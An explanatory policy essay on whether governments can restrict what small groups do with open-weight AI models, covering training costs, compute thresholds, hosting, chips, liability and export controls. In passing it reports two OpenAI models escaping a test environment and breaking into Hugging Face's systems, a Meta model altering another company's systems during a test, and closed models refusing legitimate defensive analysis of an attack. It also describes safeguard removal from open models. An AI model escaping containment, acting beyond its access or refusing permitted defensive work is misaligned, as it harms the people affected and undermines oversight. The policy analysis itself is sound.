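# Can small-scale AI development be restricted once open models exist?

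## What open models are and what a small group can do with them

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, keep and alter. Most people instead use models that a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic runs on its own computers. Customers send requests over the internet, and the company can refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model. A company has no such power over a model that someone has downloaded. A student with a gaming computer can run a fairly capable open-weight model at home and retrain it over a weekend without telling anyone. It is easy to see how a government might regulate the company, but harder to say whether it could regulate the student. That depends largely on what the student has and what they are doing with it.

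### Weights and training

The student's model is mostly a very large file of numbers. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A program turns the tokens into numbers, multiplies and adds them together with the numbers in the file, layer after layer, and produces a probability for every possible next token. The numbers in the file, called weights or parameters, determine the model's output for any given input, as the US telecommunications agency NTIA explains in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The program is short and usually public, so anyone who has the weights effectively has the model.

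Training finds good values for the weights. It begins with pretraining. The weights start out random, the developer feeds in trillions of tokens of text, and after each batch the training program adjusts every weight so that the model predicts the next token slightly better. This is the expensive part, and most of the model's knowledge comes from it. Everything afterwards is post-training. Fine-tuning is post-training on a smaller dataset, perhaps a few thousand sample conversations in the style or subject the developer wants. Reinforcement learning is post-training by trial and error. The model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the program makes the better attempts more likely. Developers also use post-training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and anyone who has the weights can post-train the model further.

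People often call these models "open source", which is usually wrong. Open source means that outsiders can see how the developer made the model and make it again. Mozilla compared sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found none that came with the full recipe for the training data. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that the weights are what matter for governance, and this seems right. A group without the data cannot repeat the pretraining, but it doesn't need to, because the weights already contain the result.

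### Why nobody can take a release back

A copy of a weights file is identical to the original, never wears out, and is small enough for ordinary storage. The largest open model of the first seven months of 2026 had 2.78 trillion parameters, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. At one byte per parameter, that is about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on one consumer hard disk, and a model with 8 billion parameters fits on a memory stick.

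Many people also have copies of an open model from the first day. When Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B on 4 December 2026, it posted the weights on both Hugging Face, the American site where most developers publish models, and ModelScope, Alibaba's own platform in China (Faisal 2026, *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model*). An American order to remove the weights from Hugging Face would not remove the copy on ModelScope. In late October, Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 7.5 million downloads for an older Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-27B. The number of people who hold the file is certainly lower, because automated systems download it repeatedly, but any plausible correction would still leave too many people for police to visit. Some developers don't use hosting sites at all. NTIA gives the example of the French company Mistral, which released its Mixtral 8x7B through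 BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to shut down.

A developer who regrets a release can stop offering the file, and hosting sites can delete it, but people who already have copies will go on sharing them. Removal may still have some effect. NTIA notes that very large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where there is an operator who can receive a legal demand. Governments can also hope to influence future releases, even though they cannot recall past ones, because each release is a separate decision. Alibaba, for example, withheld the weights of its newest flagship, the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen4-Max. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) describes this as a break with the company's earlier practice.

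### Running, fine-tuning, heavy post-training, pretraining

People arguing about "small-scale AI development" often conflate four activities with very different costs. A group can run an existing model unchanged, fine-tune it on a small dataset, do heavy post-training on it, or pretrain a new model from scratch. Heavy post-training means long reinforcement learning or further training on billions of tokens, usually to add skills the model lacked.

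A rule of thumb gives the computation for the last three. Training takes about 6 × parameters × training tokens, in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Processing a token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations each, which makes 6. Many big models now use only some of their parameters on each token, and for those only the active parameters count.

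Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on 10 million tokens, about as much text as 75 novels, takes 6 × 8 billion × 10 million, or 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP. An H100, the Nvidia data-centre chip that serves as the usual unit of AI computing capacity, peaks at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and real training runs reach perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, one H100 finishes the job in about 20 minutes.

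The same sum for the other activities, with token counts chosen for illustration, gives this for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Activity | What changes in the weights | Tokens | FLOP | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Nothing | 1,000 | 1.6 × 10^13 | Seconds |
| Fine-tuning | Small adjustments | 10 million | 4.8 × 10^17 | 20 minutes |
| Heavy post-training | Larger adjustments, often for new skills | 10 billion | 4.8 × 10^20 | 14 days |
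| Pretraining | Everything, starting from random values | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 58 years |

A server with eight such chips, which a small company can rent, cuts the 14 days to under two and the 58 years to about seven. Reinforcement learning takes more computation than the table shows, because the model has to generate all the attempts before they can be graded. Training a leading model is even further out of reach. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take sixteen H100s 29 years. A small group today can therefore do the first three things in the table with a small model but cannot pretrain anything near the frontier, though better methods keep expanding what modest hardware can do.

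Memory is often a tighter limit than time. Fitting a model into memory to run it is fairly easy, because users can store each weight in fewer bits with a modest loss of quality. 8 billion weights take 16 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Compressed this way, Alibaba's December release runs on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes, according to *阿里千問Qwen4首款開放權重模型登場！支援百萬Token、24GB顯卡也能跑* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報. Fine-tuning all the weights of the 8-billion-parameter model in the ordinary way needs well over 100 gigabytes, which is more than the 80 gigabytes on an H100.

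Low-rank adapters reduce the memory needed to fine-tune a model. They freeze the original weights and train a small correction beside each large block of them, so a block of 16.8 million weights might need only 131,000 new numbers. Training programs keep several extra values in memory for every number they adjust, so freezing more than 99% of the numbers avoids most of that extra memory use.

A small group can still fail. It has to assemble the data, notice when a training run has gone wrong and repeat it. In a survey of 1,411 developers that Mozilla published in September, 18% named fine-tuning or customising as a difficulty with open models, and 27% named the cost of computing. These developers had ordinary commercial aims and legal access to help, so a group evading a restriction may find the work harder. Still, fewer than a fifth of them mentioned fine-tuning, which is weak support for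 a restriction that relies on its difficulty.

### The open-weight field in December 2026

Chinese companies release the strongest open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the leading open models' scores on a combined index of benchmarks with the dates when publicly available closed models first scored as high. On 3 December the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The other major Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models. Western companies have been more active recently. Mistral, Meta, Nvidia, Thinking Machines and Reflection all released notable open models this autumn, according to *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's autumn report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. But most American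 open models above 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of the year were adaptations of Chinese ones, 华尔街见闻 reports.

Three months is at the short end of the estimates. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, up from the three months it measured in October 2025, and Mozilla estimated 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, where it matters more for safety. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* shows that the top open model, GLM-5.3, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier on a set of tests. An analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, put the gap at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten on tests with secret ones. One likely reason for the difference is that developers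 can tune their models, on purpose or by accident, to questions they have seen.

The gap also varies between tests, which averages hide. In Hugging Face figures reported by 凤凰网, the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of the tasks in a software-engineering test, compared with 74% for the leader. In a test of scientific work on a computer, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 13% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%.

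The gap is wider for a small group than any of these numbers, because the strongest open models are far too big for its machines. Mozilla found that, as of September, the best open model that runs on a single server was ten points below the top score on a widely used capability index, and the best that runs on a single graphics chip was 23 points below. A group can rent larger machines, but then it depends on the company that owns them. All these comparisons also use closed models that the public can buy, and Raschka points out that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

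It is hard to determine how many modified versions of open models are in circulation. Hugging Face had 3,192,960 public models in late October, but that total includes originals as well as modifications. Its summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research, listed 151,448 derivatives of the Qwen family, growing by 180 to 210 a day, followed by 82,506 derivatives of Google's models. By the end of November the Qwen figure had passed 170,000, which fits that rate of growth. Fortune (2026) reports that Alibaba claims more than 300,000. The Qwen figures may differ because they count different things. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* reports 113,000 models with Qwen as their base in mid-2025 and over 200,000 that merely carried a Qwen tag.

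Most of these files matter little. Many are the same model in a compressed or converted form, and 华尔街见闻 reports that 85.6% of all models on the site have had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime, while 1.5% account for nearly all the traffic. But some of the altered models are popular. Thousands of versions have had their safeguards deliberately removed, according to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, and two of the models trending on Hugging Face in October had "uncensored" in their names and about two million downloads each.

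### What "unsanctioned" can mean

Nearly everything described in the last few paragraphs is legal, which the phrase "unsanctioned AI development" can obscure. "Unsanctioned" has at least three meanings. It can mean that the work is illegal because a statute or court forbids it. It can mean that the work is unlicensed, because the group breaks the developer's release terms or lacks a permit in a country that requires one. Or it can mean only that nobody supervises the work, which is true of almost every hobbyist who has fine-tuned a model.

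Licence terms do little to restrict how open models are used. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway, which Özcan and colleagues cite as evidence that such terms are hard to enforce. Alibaba's December release carries the Apache 2.0 licence, which barely limits use. The main existing legal duties apply to training runs far larger than a small group could attempt. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights over the summer and decided against it. A legislature could quickly change the law, but a ban would make a great deal of unsupervised work illegal without making it any easier to detect.

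Whether such a law works depends on whether it must stop every small group or only most of them. Suppose that ten thousand small groups would otherwise do some piece of work that a government wants to prevent, and that takedowns, licensing and occasional prosecutions deter 99 in every 100, leaving a hundred that carry on. If the work is making fraudulent messages or abusive pictures, the harm is roughly proportional to the number of people doing it, so the law prevents nearly all of it. But if any one of the remaining hundred groups could cause a catastrophe by itself, the law may do little more than delay it.

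## The case against restricting small-scale development

Many people who work with open models think governments should not try to restrict what small groups do with them. They mainly argue that a ban binds people who obey the law while everyone else keeps their copies, that it pushes the work into places where nobody can observe it, and that it does great harm to research, competition, privacy and national independence. These arguments support each other, because a rule that achieves little isn't worth even moderate harm. Most of the people making them are thinking of bans on open models rather than limits on a student with a gaming computer. But small groups cannot pretrain a strong model themselves, so cutting off open models is the most obvious way to restrict them.

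### The July letter and who signed it

The best-known statement of this view is Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, published on 24 July 2026. Moonshot had just announced Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models, and officials in Washington were discussing a ban on Chinese models. The first 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral and Hugging Face. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that altered versions are hard to trace. They still oppose prohibition, arguing that open models let companies and universities build on advanced AI without paying frontier prices, prevent a few suppliers from controlling the technology, and give defenders tools as good as the attackers'.

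OpenAI and Google did not sign the letter at first, but both did within days, after news coverage had focused on their absence (Masnick, 2026, *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*). By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, according to Microsoft's posting of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never asked for a ban on open models and preferred other measures, such as mandatory safety tests. He also disputed the letter's claim about defence, and thought it at least as likely that wide access would help attackers more than defenders.

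Almost everyone in this dispute has money at stake. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, points out that Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, and that Replit, a coding company that signed, builds its product on other firms' models and wants them cheap. OpenAI may want the government to interfere less with releases. On the other side, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies that sell closed models gain when officials scrutinise open ones. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, call this regulatory capture, in which rules written for safety end up protecting the largest companies. Because both sides have strong financial interests, those interests do little to settle who is right.

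### Laws bind the people who obey them

The first argument, made by the AI reporter Tony Peng, is that a US ban "would only stop legitimate American companies and researchers", while bad actors abroad would download the weights anyway. Amodei says much the same about banning American businesses from using Chinese models, since criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The argument seems right about that particular policy, because a Commerce Department order telling companies to stop using a model will not make someone planning a fraud delete it.

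A restriction can have an effect even if some people break it, as people break every law. Its value depends on how many people it stops, how much it slows the others, and how much harm the others can do. Many people who would misuse a model are only mildly motivated and would not go looking for a forbidden file. A group that has to hide will find it harder to recruit, rent servers or ask for help when a training run fails. If possession is an offence, police can also act before anyone gets hurt.

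The objection that "only the law-abiding will comply" is strong against a ban on using open models but much weaker against a ban on releasing them, provided that all the countries where the developers work adopt the ban. Small groups get their base models from companies like Alibaba, Meta and Moonshot, which have offices, bank accounts and governments they obey. A law that only these companies obeyed would still cut off new open models, though it would do nothing about the copies people already have.

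Critics compare this argument to the American slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, replies that governments around the world have banned guns anyway, to the great benefit of public safety. MacCarthy also thinks dangerous weights would be harder to obtain than people assume, because users would have to get them from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. MacCarthy therefore expects ordinary businesses to have about as little interest in a banned model as in a list of stolen credit cards.

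The comparison holds for ordinary users and suppliers. In both cases the law works mainly by making shops stop selling and casual buyers lose interest, and it can do that without catching every determined criminal.

The comparison with gun control fails because model weights can be copied. Somebody has to manufacture, steal or smuggle every gun, so each seizure reduces the supply, and as legal sales fall the remaining guns become scarcer and more expensive. One surviving copy of a model's weights can supply everybody at a price near zero. MacCarthy's point about servers holds for the largest models, which need expensive hardware that few people own, but not for a model that fits on a memory stick and runs at home.

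Weights do go out of date much faster than guns, which makes a ban easier. If releases stopped tomorrow, people with copies could improve them only by post-training. How much this helps depends on the danger. In cybersecurity, an attacker with a two-year-old model may face defenders with much better ones. But a model that can help someone make a dangerous pathogen will still be able to do so in two years, so a ban has to come before the first such model is released.

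### Pushing the work out of sight

A restriction could also be worse than none. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (April 2026) that if governments cut off access without offering a supervised alternative, people turn to informal channels, foreign providers and smuggled hardware. Regulators then see less than before, and the danger moves elsewhere without shrinking.

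Most of the evidence is about related subjects. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the consultancy Gartner, 69% said their organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. Gomes also points to the growth of Hugging Face and to free programs for running models at home, where no cloud company can monitor them.

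This evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but not that restrictions increase the total danger. The smuggling case involves chips, and the network was caught. The survey covers office workers who used public AI tools against their employers' rules, with no comparison to companies that had no such rules. Hugging Face grew while open models were legal, so a ban cannot have caused its growth.

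Gomes's argument holds only if a ban makes the remaining work dangerous enough to outweigh the risk it removes. Suppose that a ban ends the activities behind a fraction *q* of the total risk, and that the rest continue in secret and become *r* times as dangerous. The new total is (1 − *q*) × *r* times the old one, so the ban backfires only if *r* is greater than 1 / (1 − *q*). If *q* is one half, the hidden work must become more than twice as dangerous as it was. But a ban might persuade 99% of groups to stop and remove only 5% of the risk, because the groups that stopped posed little risk. An increase of about 5% in the danger from the others would then cancel the benefit. This is the best version of the argument, and it could well be true of a badly aimed ban, but Gomes does not estimate *q* or *r*.

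A ban would hide the part of small-scale development that is now public, such as the altered models that people upload under their own account names and the questions they ask on forums. Researchers can count "uncensored" models today because people post them openly. Losing that visibility would matter, but less than the phrase "driving it underground" suggests, because some of the activity, such as a student training a downloaded model at home, is already hidden.

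Gomes's preferred alternative is to govern the hardware. A proposed system called FlexHEG would put a tamper-proof security processor alongside each AI chip. It could measure how much computation the chip did and prove, for example, that a training run stayed below a certain number of FLOP, without revealing the model or the data. Gomes suggests three initial rules:

- Chips would produce a signed record of every training run above a threshold set well below frontier level.
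- Models at roughly frontier level would run only on verified chips, so that nobody could make unauthorised copies.
- Chips would have to check in periodically with an authority, and would lose some of their capability if they failed to.

Gomes's own objection to the European Union's AI Act also applies to the first rule. The Act places its heaviest duties on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and Gomes points out that removing a model's safeguards takes negligible computation, far below any such threshold. A logging threshold low enough to catch it would also log nearly every hobbyist. The second rule is hard to reconcile with openness, since people can't download a model and use it as they like if it runs only where an authority has verified the chip. For the most capable models, Gomes has in effect proposed restricting release.

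The paper acknowledges other limits. Existing chips would keep working for years without the new processor. Gomes replies that the scheme needs to cover only new chips, which gradually replace the old ones, but one old chip is enough to fine-tune a small model. The plan also depends on Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC agreeing to take part, and on methods for verifying training at scale that are still in development. Governments could use the same controls to spy on legitimate research or shut down computing they dislike, so Gomes wants several parties to approve any enforcement action. Gomes also accepts that licensing and access limits can reduce real risks, particularly from extreme capabilities, and claims only that displacement may offset the gains if there are no supervised alternatives. This is a reason to offer such alternatives alongside a restriction, but it does not show that restriction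 is futile.

### Research, competition and privacy

The harms of restriction are easier to demonstrate. Researchers who study how models work need to inspect and modify their internals, which companies selling closed models rarely allow. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

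Hugging Face had a more urgent need in July, when two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into its systems. According to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's closed models, but the models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated studying an attack like launching one. The staff finished the job with a version of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. A closed-model company could fix this by giving trusted defenders a less restricted version, but the victim of an attack may not have time to apply for one.

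Start-ups rely on open models too. The start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies sent their own letter on 22 July, citing a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. JP Schnapper-Casteras, a venture capital partner who reports this for the Atlantic Council, asks how a ban on Chinese models would apply to one that an American start-up had improved, or to a derivative later hosted in Europe. There are hundreds of thousands of Qwen derivatives, so officials would face such questions constantly, and a start-up that couldn't afford a lawyer might avoid open models altogether.

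Privacy is another reason to run a model locally. The law firm Mishcon de Reya lists the analysis of sensitive data and regulated professional work among the legitimate uses of open models. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send patient records to an outside company.

The size of these burdens depends on the rule. A licensing system could exempt universities and hospitals, and a rule aimed only at the most dangerous models would not affect most start-ups. Hobbyists and very small companies would still suffer most under almost any system, because they are the least able to handle paperwork.

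### Independence, and handing the field to China

For many governments, open weights are the only way to have capable AI that a foreign country cannot switch off. According to figures Gomes cites, only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs. In June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, observe that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day with a promise of borderless access, and that Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Qwen a day later. They treat these releases as responses to the order. Training a model takes longer than that, so the order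 can have affected only the timing and marketing of the releases, but it clearly gave foreign customers a reason to take such offers seriously.

Free model weights give a country only partial independence. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) argues that Chinese companies give weights away to sell related products and services, which creates a new dependency. A country can keep using the weights it has, but it still needs a supplier for the next version.

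Several writers conclude that American limits would let Chinese developers dominate the field. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year. It argues that shutting down American open releases would not slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. Masnick likewise thinks restrictions would guarantee that developers build the open ecosystem on foreign tools. Brookings compares a ban on Chinese models to the US tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which raised prices for Americans while Chinese carmakers took over markets elsewhere.

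This is a good argument against the United States acting alone, but it depends on China continuing to publish. The Chinese government could stop its companies from releasing weights at any time, as Tech Policy Press notes. On 16 October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, which would cover the deployment of some models abroad but exempt access over the internet, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Less than a week later, an account affiliated with Chinese state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas (*China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026), so for now the releases continue with official permission.

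American pressure can also affect the supply. New US limits on the use of overseas data centres, together with efforts by OpenAI and Anthropic to stop rivals from training on their models' outputs, are delaying major Chinese releases such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). This is more recent evidence against the view of Graylin and Rosenwasser, who argue that three years of chip controls failed, since the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed. A group that already has GLM-5.3 can keep using it despite the delay, but will wait longer for a better model.

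## The case for partial regulation

Supporters of partial regulation accept much of the case against a ban. They argue that rules can still make dangerous small-scale work rarer, slower and less capable, and that this is worthwhile even if some of it continues.

A small group depends on other people for almost everything. A student who fine-tunes a model at home needs a company to pretrain it, a website to host it and a manufacturer to make the graphics card, and a more ambitious project may also need rented servers. Only a few companies provide each of these, and most of them have offices and bank accounts, so a government can enforce rules on them. Policy writers call these stages chokepoints. A rule at a chokepoint can stop a group from getting new models, hardware or server time, but it rarely takes away what the group already has.

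### The decision to release weights

The earliest chokepoint is the developer's decision to publish a model. A rule on publication would bind perhaps a few dozen companies worldwide, and the government wouldn't need to know anything about the users. Small groups wouldn't get any future model that the rule held back, but they could keep every model they had already downloaded and fine-tune it indefinitely.

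Regulation could restrict some releases without banning them all. Özcan and colleagues reject the idea that a model must be either open or closed. A developer could, for example, first offer a model through its own servers, then give the weights to vetted researchers, and publish them only if nothing alarming turned up. Like Anthropic, MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, prefers mandatory safety tests, and wants Chinese models to face the same ones as any others. Ten days later, MacCarthy added that tests have no force unless the government also bans the models that fail them. If so, this approach would still ban some models, and how restrictive it is would depend on how many fail.

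The Trump administration now runs a voluntary safety review for advanced models, but the review apparently excludes open-weight ones. MacCarthy thinks this makes no sense, and gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. During a cybersecurity test, a contractor's mistake left the model connected to the internet, and it altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, which would apparently have exempted that version from review.

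Testers can remove an open model's safeguards first and measure what the weights can do without them. OpenAI did a version of this in 2025, before it released its gpt-oss open models. This approach answers the common objection that testing open models is pointless because users can strip out the safeguards within minutes, and it works whether or not developers can build safeguards that survive further training. MacCarthy answers the objection differently, and points out that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, for instance by fine-tuning them through the developer's own service. That reply is weaker, because the developer of a closed model can notice the misuse and close the account.

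### Hosting sites and business users

A rule for hosting sites would apply to Hugging Face, ModelScope and a few others. One option under discussion in Washington is to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to the legal site Lawfare. Even some opponents of export controls see intermediaries as a sensible place to act. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the government should abandon export controls that don't work and pay more attention to the firms that provide access to models.

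A hosting rule would deprive small groups of a convenient and fairly trustworthy source of models. Hugging Face shows who uploaded a file and how often people have downloaded it, and it offers versions that other users have already compressed or improved. Someone who gets a model from a stranger has to check that it is genuine, although for well-known models they can do this by comparing its digital fingerprint with a published one. A group that already has the weights would lose only updates and other people's modifications. It could also pass its copy on, so a hosting rule is much more effective on the day a model is released than a year later.

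Rules on business use would bind any company that worries about lawsuits. A start-up would have to stop building its product on a forbidden model, even if it had the weights on its own servers. The rules would have almost no direct effect on a hobbyist or a criminal group.

Partial regulation could also indirectly discourage the release of new open models, because businesses help pay for them. Tech Policy Press reports that Alibaba and Moonshot now seek a share of the revenue when outside companies sell access to their largest open models. If American companies could not run these models, the developers would earn less from them and have less reason to publish the next ones. The size of this effect is unclear, since Chinese developers also publish to attract talent and investors.

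### Rented computers and chips

Most small groups that need a server with eight data-centre chips would rent one. Regulators could require cloud companies to check customers' identities, refuse certain customers and report suspicious training runs. The US Commerce Department proposed similar requirements in January 2024 for foreign customers training large models, but the reporting rule never took effect, and President Trump later revoked the executive order behind it.

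A group with the weights but no access to rented servers could still use its own hardware. A good gaming card does roughly a sixth as many operations a second as an H100, so heavy post-training that takes an H100 14 days would take the card about twelve weeks, if the group could fit the job into the card's memory. Every failed attempt would add another twelve weeks. The slower speed is an obstacle to ambitious projects, but it hardly affects an ordinary fine-tune, which would take about two hours instead of 20 minutes.

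Cloud companies also can't easily tell what a customer is doing. They know who is paying, how many chips the customer has and for how long. A harmful fine-tune that uses one chip for 20 minutes looks much like any other short rental. The company could tell them apart by inspecting the customer's files, but that would destroy the privacy that hospitals and banks pay for. An identity check would mainly deter people who are afraid to give their name.

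Rules on chip sales bind Nvidia, its competitors, the factories that make their chips and the dealers who sell them. *The Fable Fiasco*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, explains that officials find physical products easier to control than software because they can record serial numbers, assess where buyers store the goods and visit to check that the goods are still there. Such registries and inspections suit data centers but not gaming cards, which shops sell to anyone.

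Chip rules affect small groups mostly through the supply of new models, because a group that already owns one suitable chip and a set of weights keeps both. A company that can't buy enough chips trains weaker models or publishes them later. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, American chip controls have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of their Chinese rivals, though those rivals are finding ways around the controls.

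### Penalties for users

A legislature can also forbid the small group's own conduct. It could criminalize possessing certain weights or training a model for certain purposes, or let victims sue whoever altered a model that harmed them. This is the only measure on this list that in principle binds everybody, including people who already have the weights, but in practice people will comply only to the extent that they fear getting caught.

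The group keeps all its technical abilities but can no longer use them openly. It can't advertise for members, publish its results under its own name or sell them to a respectable customer. This matters a great deal to a start-up and somewhat to a hobbyist who enjoys the recognition. A person planning mass murder already expects life in prison, so an additional charge for unlicensed fine-tuning will do little to deter them, though it may allow police to arrest them sooner.

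Civil liability works best against defendants with money, so most of its effect falls on developers and hosts. Courts then have to decide how far a developer is liable when others modify its model. According to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, China's Supreme People's Court has taken a fault-based approach to generative AI, under which a provider is liable for harm only if a court finds it was at fault. Under a standard like this, a developer who tested a model carefully before publishing it would probably not be liable for harm caused by a later fine-tune. This rewards careful release, but victims could then sue only the small group that fine-tuned the model, which may be anonymous or have no money.

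### Why compute thresholds miss fine-tuners

The main existing AI laws apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Developers of models above it must publish information about them and report critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

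Legislators like these thresholds because developers can work out in advance whether they will cross one, and because the thresholds spare small companies. They suit pretraining, where more computation generally produces a more capable model. But fine-tuning starts from a model that somebody else has already trained, so it needs far less computation. It would take about 21 million repeats of the 20-minute fine-tune of the 8-billion-parameter model to reach the EU threshold, and 208 million to reach California's.

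The EU has a separate rule for people who modify a model. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a modifier becomes the legal provider of a general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the modifier can't find or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. A new provider of a model without systemic risk has to document only the modification, including any new training data.

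The table compares these lines with what a small group might do, using the same assumptions about the H100 as before.

| Amount of computation | FLOP | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model | 4.8 × 10^17 | 20 minutes |
| Heavy post-training of the same model | 4.8 × 10^20 | 14 days |
| A third of that model's pretraining | 2.4 × 10^23 | 19 years |
| A third of Kimi K2.5's training | 1.9 × 10^24 | 155 years |
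| EU threshold for systemic risk | 10^25 | 800 years |
| California's threshold | 10^26 | 8,000 years |

Even heavy post-training of the 8-billion-parameter model uses only 1/500 of the compute that would make someone its provider. The one-third test also becomes more lenient as the original model gets bigger. A company could modify Kimi K2.5, which is far more capable, using more than twice the compute that pretrained the small model, and still not become its provider. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, Kimi K2.5 is also below the EU's systemic-risk threshold, although the Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

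Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. Hobbyists sometimes train tiny language models from scratch as an exercise. Training one with 124 million parameters on 10 billion tokens takes about 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP, 15 times as much as the fine-tune, and produces a model that can barely write a coherent paragraph. Any threshold low enough to catch someone removing the safeguards from a capable model would also catch this exercise, because it would count only the computation they used, not the capabilities of the model they started with.

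A law can regulate uses of AI instead of training runs. The AI Act bans some uses regardless of how much computation anyone used, although it exempts individuals from the duties of an AI user when their activity is purely personal. A law can also require a model's original developer to assess what the model could do after someone fine-tunes it to cause harm. A training-compute threshold then only has to identify the developers who must make this assessment, which it does fairly well if it is low enough to include the best open models.

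### Which export controls can work

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule controlling exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The rule excluded models whose weights were already public. Gomes calls this a paradox because it left most open development outside the controls. The exclusion was sensible in one respect, though, because requiring an export licence does little to restrict a file that foreigners can already download. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025.

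The June 2026 order to Anthropic was instead a letter requiring the company to get a licence before foreigners could use two particular models. The order left open whether a company "exports" anything when a foreigner sends a question to its model and gets an answer, and Harvard Law Review published an essay on that question the same month. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), published by Foreign Policy In Focus, cites the reversal as evidence that such a restriction is hard to sustain while similar models are available elsewhere.

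R Street seems to go too far in concluding from the episode that export controls can work only where there is a physical chokepoint. Anthropic had disabled both models worldwide by midnight, without anyone seizing any hardware, because it was a single company that could switch them off and was unwilling to defy the government.

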